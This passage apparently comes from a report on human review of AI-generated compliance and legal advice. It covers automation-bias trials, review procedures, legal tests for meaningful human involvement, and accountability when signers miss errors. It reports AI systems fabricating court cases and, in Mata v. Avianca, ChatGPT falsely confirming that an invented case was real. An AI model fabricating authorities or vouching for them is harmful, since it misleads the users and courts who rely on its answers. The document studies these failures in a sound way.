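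These people may have checked without mentioning it. Someone telling a story about a landlord, for example, may leave out the half-hour she spent reading the housing rules. Owens and colleagues therefore treat 17.3 per cent as the minimum share of people who verify.

That is reasonable for the people in the sample, but it may not be for users in general. People who write about their legal problems on Reddit are unlikely to be typical, and the sample misses anyone who relied on a chatbot and told nobody. The figure for asking a forum is even harder to generalise, and probably too high, because people entered the sample by posting on a forum.

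The quality of review also varied between forums. Posts in the three technology forums drew an average of 38.4 reactions each, compared with 2.5 in the three legal forums. But about 66 per cent of the human replies in the legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11 per cent in the technology forums, where people more often congratulated the writer or asked whether the story was true. A user who wants her advice checked would probably do better on a legal forum, even with far fewer replies.

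Among writers who reported a clear result, good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1, but people enjoy posting about success more than failure, and nobody independently confirmed these outcomes. A good outcome may also be weak evidence that the advice was correct. In one account, a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving an AI-written letter that cited the law. The tenant learned that the letter had worked, but the landlord may not have checked the law either.

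## Review procedures that have been tested

A firm can give its staff a review procedure to follow before they accept an AI system's answer, but nobody can do this for a tenant using a chatbot alone. Researchers have tested several such procedures on doctors, students and paid online participants. None of these trials used regulatory advice, but one asked people to check figures from company reports against written rules, which is similar work.

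### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes reviewers think before they accept an AI's answer. In the best-known version, reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's. If the payroll manager had written down "three years", or even "don't know", before she saw the AI's "two years", she would have had a reason to open the regulation.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove on a quarter of the questions. Under the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a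 button to see it. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, although people without AI still did far better on the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing groups must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, which could be chance. If the fall is real, forcing looks less worthwhile for an AI that is rarely wrong. If the AI gave 40 wrong answers in 1,000, the same changes would lead people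 to correct about 8 more errors and reject 48 more right answers. That may still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a needless second look.

The three designs' results did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on the full task of choosing both ingredients rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the others, it went from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change.

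The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the advice was wrong. A firm that chooses its review screen by asking staff which one they prefer may therefore choose badly. But people don't always dislike looking at a case before they see the automated advice. *Check the box!* cites an experiment on hiring in which people were more satisfied with their decisions if they read the applications before they saw an automated ranking.

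*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the skin-disease experiment that found lay people too trusting of explanations, also tested whether people should judge an image before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. The 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians who took part judged 12 images each, in one order or the other. To keep the effort equal, people who saw the AI's suggestion first judged every image again with it hidden. After both rounds, accuracy was about the same in either order.

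Seeing the AI first did increase the share of people whom Xu and colleagues call fully deferential, meaning that they were right only when the AI was. The increase was 8.4 percentage points among the public, which was not significant after adjustment, and 19 points among physicians who saw a language model's explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, concludes that doctors' ability to catch errors "depends on thinking for themselves first".

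The preprint's figures don't support a claim that strong. Each person saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong, and physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first 11.5 per cent of the time. A physician who ignored the AI completely could easily get all of those images wrong and be counted as fully deferential.

### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues found no benefit from having physicians answer before seeing the AI's answer, in a trial published in November 2026 (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

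The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. In the experiment it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken down.

The AI was wrong on every recording in that block, so the physicians' accuracy there is also the rate at which they detected its errors. Physicians who answered first scored 52 per cent and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent, on a task where guessing would score 50. With 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but their overall averages did not. The trial is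 therefore good evidence that answering first did not help, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

Among the physicians who answered first, the accuracy of first answers about murmurs did not change significantly across the blocks, but they then gave up right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96 per cent figure led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse.

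The kind of evidence available may explain much of the difference from the meal experiment. There, the AI overlooked an ingredient that participants could see on the plate. A physician who thinks she heard a murmur can replay the recording, but she can't point to the murmur, and a second listen may leave her less sure. The meal experiment also pooled three forcing designs, only one of which required participants to answer first.

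If this explanation is right, answering first should help most with questions that a reviewer can settle by opening a text, such as how long to keep a record. It should help less when she has to judge whether a firm's safety measures are "adequate", because her first answer rests on an impression, which a confidently worded AI answer can lead her to abandon. No one has tested this prediction on regulatory questions.

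A firm can also use the first answer without relying on the reviewer to stick to it. From the second block on, physicians with the AI's help were less accurate than the answer-first group had been alone. If a firm records both answers, it can send every changed answer to another reviewer. Xu and colleagues similarly propose a second human opinion whenever the AI significantly alters an initial judgement. The main drawback is that a full first answer takes time. A reviewer could write down only the rule and the number she expects, but no trial has tested that shortcut.

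### Warnings at the moment of acceptance

Reading a warning takes far less time than writing a first answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning and came from the same researchers who had earlier given 44 Pakistani doctors partly wrong advice. In the new study, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

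One group of doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families. Qazi and colleagues report that the group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. In their earlier trial, partly wrong advice had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points compared with sound advice. The cues might therefore recover about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

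The result doesn't show how much each of the two cues contributed. The light for each case probably contributed more, because the benchmark figure resembles the 96 per cent that may have misled the physicians listening to heart sounds. Besides prompting attention, the light passes on a second opinion from three other models, which may have detected the error.

The light can help only when the other models detect the error. They may detect errors that researchers plant in one model's answer more easily than errors that all the models make. If they also fail to detect a missing requirement, the light will turn green, and a reviewer might check less than she would without a light. A trial would have to include wrong advice with a green light to measure that danger.

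General warnings have been less effective. In *Check the box!*, 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that had misjudged three applicants per job. Participants who had read that such systems make errors opened an average of 15 pages of detail in the first task, compared with 8 for those without the warning, but they chose no better. Both groups picked more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room for improvement.

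In a related experiment, some of the same researchers also explained the AI's possible shortcomings to participants (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024, *The application of AI in digital HRM*). The explanation did not change the relationship between how much people searched and how well they chose. Training may work better than a line of text. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which people who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than people who only received prompts to verify.

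### Making reviewers correct or justify

On some review forms, anyone who rejects an answer must also supply the right one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this requirement on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and had to say whether the greenhouse gas figure given with each table was correct. The figures were presented as extracted by an AI, but the researchers had prepared them. Half the workers also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong.

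Those workers marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent without the requirement, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and time. Four of the seven figures that counted towards these results were wrong. In a firm where only 4 per cent of answers are wrong, rejecting fewer correct answers would save a lot of work, while the additional missed errors would be few but possibly expensive.

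Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct them. A reviewer with a mild doubt could then flag an answer without having to do twenty minutes of research. That removes the imbalance in the Home Office's form, where rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. The firm still has to pay for the research, and no trial has compared the two arrangements.

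The kind of error affected how often workers caught it far more than the form did. Workers caught 82 per cent of figures with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot, although every screen included a summary of the rules. In one table, only 21 per cent of workers accepted the AI's correct figure. Seeing why it was correct required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

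A bonus for the most accurate 10 per cent made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Among Vinas's physicians, attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on how often they gave the drug, but Beck's team had attitude scores for about ten times as many people.

A sign-off form can also ask users to give reasons for their decision. In *Check the box!*, the participants who learned that they were responsible also expected to explain their decision afterwards. They felt more responsible than the others but did not check more or choose better. The researchers never collected the explanations, so the experiment did not test the effect of writing them.

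The same paper cites earlier research in which people did better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. A form might therefore work better with the question "Which section did you open, and what does it say?" than with "Why do you agree?", which a reviewer can answer by copying the AI's reasons.

### Full review for the answers that matter most

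A second reviewer can help if the check is independent, as it was in Westbrook's simulation with nurses. Firms should be careful about giving much weight to agreement between two reviewers. Beck and colleagues warn that when several people have seen the same AI output, it may have influenced them all in the same way, so their agreement can overstate quality.

Independent second reviews take extra staff time, so a firm might keep them for the most consequential answers. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, in *Organisational integration is key*, recommends concentrating human involvement at "points of consequence", such as licensing decisions, enforcement and compliance assessments. It considers AI better suited to lower-risk work, such as checking whether an application is complete. The ministry cites no trial for this advice, but a simple calculation supports it. The firm with 1,000 answers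 a month and 120 hours of reviewers' time could spend seven minutes on each answer, or half an hour on each of 100 answers and about four and a half minutes on each of the other 900.

Choosing the 100 is the difficult part. If staff sort by how alarming the AI's answer looks, they may give "you do not need a licence" only a quick review, although it could be the most expensive mistake of the month. They can avoid this by sorting by the question instead, and giving a full review to any question that decides whether a product goes on sale, a filing goes to a regulator or a record is destroyed, whatever the AI answers.

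### What an acceptance rate shows

None of these procedures measures how well a firm's own reviewers work. The EU's draft Annex 22 for drug manufacturers would require some evidence of this. According to ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, when a model informs a person's decision, the description of the model's intended use should set out that person's responsibilities. The firm should monitor the person's training and consistent performance "as with any other manual process" and keep records. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the firm has tested the model, this may mean reviewing or testing every output under a written procedure.

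The draft treats the reviewer as part of the process that needs testing, which few other sign-off rules do. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) notes that the draft appeared with proposed revisions to the chapters on documentation and computer systems. The passages that ECA quotes do not define consistent performance.

The share of answers that reviewers accept is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose four firms each get 1,000 answers a month and accept 980 of them.

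| Firm | Wrong answers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Detection rate | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 40 | 12 | 8 | 30% | 28 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 80 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 19 | 20% | 4 |

All four firms have an acceptance rate of 98 per cent. Firm A has perfect reviewers, while Firm C lets through 80 errors a month. Firm D is fairly safe because its AI is good, although its reviewers mostly reject sound advice. But if a firm knows how often its AI errs, the acceptance rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors its reviewers can be catching. If 4 per cent of answers are wrong and reviewers reject only 2 per cent of answers, they can't be catching more than half of the errors.

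### Seeded errors

A firm can measure the detection rate directly by placing known mistakes among the real answers and counting how many the reviewers catch. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) recommends this to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard. Neely also wants firms to set thresholds at which the AI must defer.

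A test with few seeded errors gives only a very rough estimate of the detection rate. The table shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one after a test with 20 seeded errors.

| Caught out of 20 | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 16 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 18 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

A team that catches 16 of 20 test errors might miss anywhere from 2 to 17 of 40 real errors a month. If the firm requires a score of at least 16, a team with a true catch rate of 70 per cent will pass about one time in four, and a team with a true rate of 85 per cent will fail about one time in six. If a team catches 80 of 100, the plausible range for its true rate narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. Comparing individuals is even harder. If one reviewer catches nine of ten and a colleague six of ten, the difference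 could easily be due to chance.

The choice of seeded errors can change the score as much as the reviewers' skill. A team that catches 82 per cent of wrong digits and 31 per cent of misapplied rules, like the workers in Beck's experiment, would score about 69 per cent on a test with 15 wrong digits and 5 misapplied rules. With 5 wrong digits and 15 misapplied rules, it would score about 44 per cent. A firm that seeds invented citations because they are easy to make will learn little about whether its reviewers notice missing requirements. To test that, it can delete one duty from a correct list.

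Seeding errors might also keep reviewers alert, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Check the box!* recommends building errors into the system and pointing them out when users overlook them. It cites studies of process control in which people who had experienced the system's failures during training relied on it less afterwards. No trial appears to have tested whether seeding errors into everyday compliance work improves detection. Somebody also has to remove every seeded error before anyone acts on it, and if a firm seeds too many, its reviewers will be more suspicious than usual and the test will overstate how well they normally detect errors.

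### Time logs and audits

Time logs take almost no effort to keep, but total time is a poor measure of care. Beck's workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. In *Check the box!*, by contrast, people who spent longer on the pages of applicant detail, and opened more of them, chose better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. The two times probably measured different things, since Beck's workers had everything on one screen, while the hiring dashboard's mistakes were visible only to people who opened those pages. A compliance team would learn more from a log of whether the reviewer opened the regulation than from how many minutes she spent. Total time can still expose extreme cases, such as denials signed in 1.2 seconds.

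Auditors look for real errors in answers that reviewers have accepted. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Price, in which experts would spot-check or audit random samples over time instead of having clinicians watch the system constantly.

At Firm B, 28 of the 980 accepted answers are wrong. An expert who audits 50 of them at random has a 23 per cent chance of finding no errors. If she audits 100, the chance falls to 5 per cent. If she finds three errors in 100, the firm can estimate that about 29 of the 980 are wrong. Its reviewers caught 12 errors, so their estimated detection rate is 12 out of 41, or about 29 per cent. The plausible range is wide, from 13 to 67 per cent, but the estimate is based on errors the AI actually makes. The auditor has to answer each question without seeing the AI's answer, or she may accept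 the same mistakes.

Audits can also reveal changes in the AI, which individual reviewers seem bad at noticing. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect these changes, because they can monitor patterns across many cases. A firm could do this on a small scale by asking its AI the same hundred questions, with known answers, every month and after every update.

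### A worked procedure

The firm with 1,000 answers a month and 120 hours for reviewing them could combine these procedures as follows.

| Step | What the team does | Support from trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort | Before the AI answers, pick out the 100 or so questions with serious consequences | None |
| 2. Answer first | For those 100, the reviewer writes down the rules and duties she expects | Mixed: it helped with meals but not with heart sounds |
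| 3. Flag | Three other models rate every answer against the text of the rules, and the reviewer sees a coloured light | One trial, with physicians, of a similar light |
| 4. Judge | The reviewer opens the source and marks the answer as accepted, wrong or doubtful, and a colleague writes any correction | Indirect: people who had to supply corrections missed more errors |
| 5. Second review | If the reviewer changed her first answer after seeing the AI's, a colleague answers the question without seeing either | Some: independent second checks helped in a simulation with nurses |
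| 6. Seed | Each month, five known errors go in among the 100, and reviewers learn which ones they missed | Indirect: experience of failures in training reduced reliance |
| 7. Audit | An expert answers 100 of the other 900 questions afresh | None |

No trial has tested the whole combination, and the steps could interfere with each other. For example, a green light might persuade a reviewer to drop a correct first answer. Steps 6 and 7 should be worth doing even if they don't make reviewers more careful, because they measure how well the other steps work.

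In theory, the firm has enough time for this work. The 100 full reviews take 50 hours at half an hour each, and the other 900 answers take 30 hours at two minutes each. Twenty second reviews add 10 hours, the seeded errors 2.5, the audit about 17 at ten minutes an answer, and twenty corrections about 3. The total is roughly 112 hours, which leaves seven or eight to prepare the seeded errors. At five seeded errors a month, the firm needs four months to collect 20 results.

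Suppose a drug maker using this procedure asks what it must do before selling a new ointment. Because the answer affects whether a product goes on sale, it gets a full review. The reviewer writes her own list, which includes process validation, and then opens the AI's list, which omits it. She marks the AI's answer as wrong, and a colleague adds the missing duty. If she instead crosses validation off her own list because the AI left it out, the question goes to someone who has seen neither list, under step 5.

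If she has never heard of process validation, her list will match the AI's and there will be no second review. Only the flag in step 3 can then catch the omission before the sale, and only if the team has given the other models the FDA's guidance as well as the regulation. The audit won't help, because it samples only the other 900 answers. The team should therefore include lists with a missing duty among its seeded errors, and give its reviewers a regulator's checklist if they keep missing these errors.

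## What a signature proves, and who answers for a confirmed error

If the drug maker's reviewer has never heard of process validation and the system raises no warning, the firm will sell its ointment with a signed approval on file. The review will not have stopped the error, but an inspector can still use the signature to find out who approved the advice.

Sign-off is meant to catch errors and assign responsibility. It can assign responsibility even when it fails to catch errors, because a signature identifies the reviewer regardless of what they missed. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Crootof and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2023. An organisation may put a person into an automated process to correct its mistakes, but also to justify its results, to slow it down or to be accountable for it. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal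 scholars Schwemer and Koivisto find it unclear which of these roles EU law expects when it gives people a right to human intervention. They ask whether a person's presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

A signature may not show that someone approved the text the firm used. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Florida appeal, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*. A lawyer told the court that he had removed invented authorities from an AI-generated draft, but the uncorrected version was filed anyway. In another case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had neither transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers found this out by obtaining an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places, and contacting the transcriber.

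Hopkins wants firms to tie each approval to a specific version of a document, so that any later change is visible. This would cost firms little and would deal with the first problem, but it would not show whether the reviewer had done more than sign.

### When the law counts a review as real

Several legal tests now exist to distinguish a real review from a formality. They apply to decisions about people, such as job applicants, or to decisions by public bodies. None of them covers a firm that asks an AI system about the firm's own duties, but they show what evidence of a real review might look like.

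The UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), provides one test. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision uses personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell them about it and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, notes that these safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026 and do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

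Organisations therefore have a reason to say their reviewers are meaningfully involved. If that is untrue and nobody challenges it, the person affected gets neither a real review nor the safeguards.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, explains the test for meaningful human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the outcome, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. In one example of meaningful involvement, a time clock flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

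According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. These employers may not know they are falling short. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* adds that a person must review every candidate, not just those with high scores. If an employer reads only the applications at the top of a ranked list, the rest are rejected by software alone.

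The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a statutory code will follow and that courts must take it into account.

These criteria concern the conditions of a review, so a reviewer could meet all of them and still miss every error. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, so its test depends on results. Conscientious reviewers can still fail it. Suppose they correct 12 of 40 wrong answers but also replace 19 of the 960 right ones with wrong ones. The firm ends up with 47 wrong answers, seven more than if nobody had reviewed them.

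### The duty to inquire

British public authorities have an older duty that might apply to officials who sign what an AI system recommends. In the 1970s, the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools, so it had to select pupils for them before the school year began. The education secretary thought there was too little time to do this, especially as teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He ordered the council to carry out the original plan, and the case reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

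Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" (quoted in *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*). The right question was whether the council was acting unreasonably, rather than whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

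Huq argues that where an authority relies heavily on an AI recommendation, reasonable steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable. An official who studied the individual case carefully but knew nothing about the tool's record might then fall short of that standard. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils about data whose origin or quality they cannot explain.

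Courts mainly let the authority decide how much to inquire, which weakens the duty. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because information about a system becomes more central to a rational decision the more the authority relies on that system. Both are arguments about how courts should apply the duty, so an official cannot yet treat either view as settled law.

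Lord Diplock's first question is useful for firms too. Purolea could have checked that its AI-written batch records were clear and complete without asking whether it was allowed to sell the drugs.

### What Parliament's committee and Colorado want to see

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, goes further than the ICO's draft. According to Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, the committee says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

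Few of the reviewers in the experiments would have met the committee's standard. The analysts in Anthropic's farm trial mostly adopted both the agent's choices and its arguments. An organisation could get closer to the standard by having reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's output, though physicians who did this when assessing heart sounds often abandoned correct answers after seeing it. The committee's proposals are not law, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond.

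Colorado has gone furthest in specifying evidence. Its law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces an earlier AI act that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Under the part on hiring, if an AI system ranks, scores or recommends a candidate, and the employer sees the output before or while deciding, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

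The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees their AI scores. She can probably rebut the presumption if she has evidence of her review. She cannot if she hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else.

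Evidence that the employer decided against the AI's output also counts. This is reasonable as one piece of evidence among several, but a firm that treated it as a target would encourage its staff to reject sound recommendations. A careful reviewer of a very accurate system might never disagree with it.

The rules also give rejected candidates a right to request human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days without using AI to assist. The presumption decides only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. Staney notes that the rules are not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

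Businesses had objected to an October draft. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the wording of the statute. He also complained that the state had not estimated what the rules would cost. The missing estimate matters because recording every review takes time that reviewers could spend on checking.

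Applied by analogy to the payroll manager who asked how long to keep her records, the legal tests would require the following.

| Test | What the payroll manager would have to show |
|---|---|
| UK GDPR, in the ICO's draft reading | She reviewed this particular answer before the firm shredded anything, understood the AI system's limits and could reject its advice |
| Duty to inquire | She asked the right question and took reasonable steps to find the information that would answer it |
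| Colorado's rules | She consulted something substantial besides the AI's answer, and had enough time, authority and expertise |

A signature alone would satisfy none of these tests. A note that she had opened the federal regulation, with the section number and the date, would help with all three. But she could have written the same note after reading only the section on two-year records, and still be wrong. The tests are therefore much better at showing that no review took place than at showing that a review missed an error.

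### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

Courts have the most experience with people who sign AI-generated errors. The leading American case is *Mata v. Avianca*, discussed at length in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026). Roberto Mata sued the airline over an injury on a 2019 flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and his lawyers replied with a brief citing six nonexistent court opinions.

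One lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the brief with ChatGPT. Another, Peter LoDuca, signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. LoDuca had not read any of the cited cases. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. Neither LoDuca's signature nor Schwartz's check involved looking up a case.

When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers vouched for them. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role".

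Such incidents have become common. The database that Williams cites listed more than 2,293 of them in 2026, though not all led to sanctions. Restrepo and colleagues point out that courts have punished lawyers whose errors were numerous or serious, or who responded evasively, but that the court in *United States v. Cohen* did not find bad faith and imposed no punishment. Supervising lawyers must also make sure that their staff check what they produce, but in a Massachusetts case a senior lawyer tried to blame interns for invented citations.

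Holding the signer responsible is fairly easy to justify in these cases. Anyone with access to a legal database can check within minutes whether a cited case exists, and lawyers are trained to do it. A client who loses money because of the error may also be able to sue for malpractice, but a business owner who confirms her own AI-generated advice has no professional to sue.

### Taxpayers who blamed the software

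Tax law deals with less expert signers. Americans sign their tax returns under penalty of perjury, and many have prepared them with software for decades. If a return contains a careless error, the IRS can add a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, unless the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith.

Blaming tax software has usually failed as a defense against penalties. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court said that tax software is only as good as the information entered into it. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), a taxpayer compared herself to the treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, who had also made mistakes while using TurboTax. The court upheld the penalty because no flaw in the program had caused her errors. It was more lenient in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), where the taxpayer had tried to report income from an unfamiliar form and made an isolated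 mistake entering it.

Courts are more sympathetic to reliance on a human adviser. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court reasoned that most taxpayers cannot recognise an error in a lawyer's or accountant's advice on a point of tax law, and that making them get a second opinion would defeat the purpose of consulting an expert. But Boyle lost because he had relied on his lawyer to file a return on time, and finding out a deadline and meeting it takes no special training.

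The distinction in *Boyle* is close to the one between errors a user can check for and errors she cannot. The software cases mostly concerned figures that taxpayers had entered wrongly, whereas a chatbot, like an accountant, can misstate the law to someone who has given it the right facts. But courts excuse reliance on an adviser only if the adviser was a competent professional, so a taxpayer who trusted a chatbot would probably have to answer for an error she had no practical way to detect.

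### What the providers disclaim

She could try to recover her loss from the chatbot's maker, but the company's terms will make that difficult. Under OpenAI's terms of October 2025, users may not use its services for tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that ChatGPT still drafts contracts and gives legal advice if asked. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Bloomberg that the company wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user.

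OpenAI's terms may also weaken a malpractice claim. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, says that such a claim needs some kind of contract to give legal advice, and the terms suggest there is none. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, thinks OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking the terms. He expects people without lawyers to suffer most, since they will keep using ChatGPT for legal advice.

LegalZoom, which sells legal forms online, has long told its customers that it is not a law firm. In 2014, South Carolina's Supreme Court found that the company was not practising law without a licence, because it only helped customers fill in forms with their own information. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a chatbot that decides which rules matter and explains what they mean.

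Roberts says nobody knows whether OpenAI's terms will be a sufficient defence. Restrepo and colleagues think claims against AI vendors may become viable, and cite a New York court that let product-liability claims against ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, go ahead over the design of an algorithm. They also argue that lawyers can foresee AI fabrications, based on a simplified mathematical model of one part of a language model, in which a run of correct passages precedes an invented case. Their model is too simple to predict when a real system will fail, but the lawyers' duty does not depend on it, because invented citations have been in the news since 2023. If lawyers can foresee fabrications, the companies that build the systems can too.

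### The moral crumple zone

In many of these arrangements, the person who signs has less control over the error than anyone else involved. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system, because blame for the system's failures falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what it did.

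One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, and operators took this to mean the valve had closed. They were easy to blame afterwards for misreading the situation, although the designers had chosen what the indicator would show.

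A payroll manager whose employer gives her an AI system and two hundred answers to approve is in a similar position. She did not choose the system or set her workload, and the advice may leave out a law she has never heard of. If she signs, the record will show that a person accepted the advice, but not the decisions that made the error likely, which will be recorded elsewhere if at all. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights makes the same complaint about organisations. It says AI developers are too free to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm.

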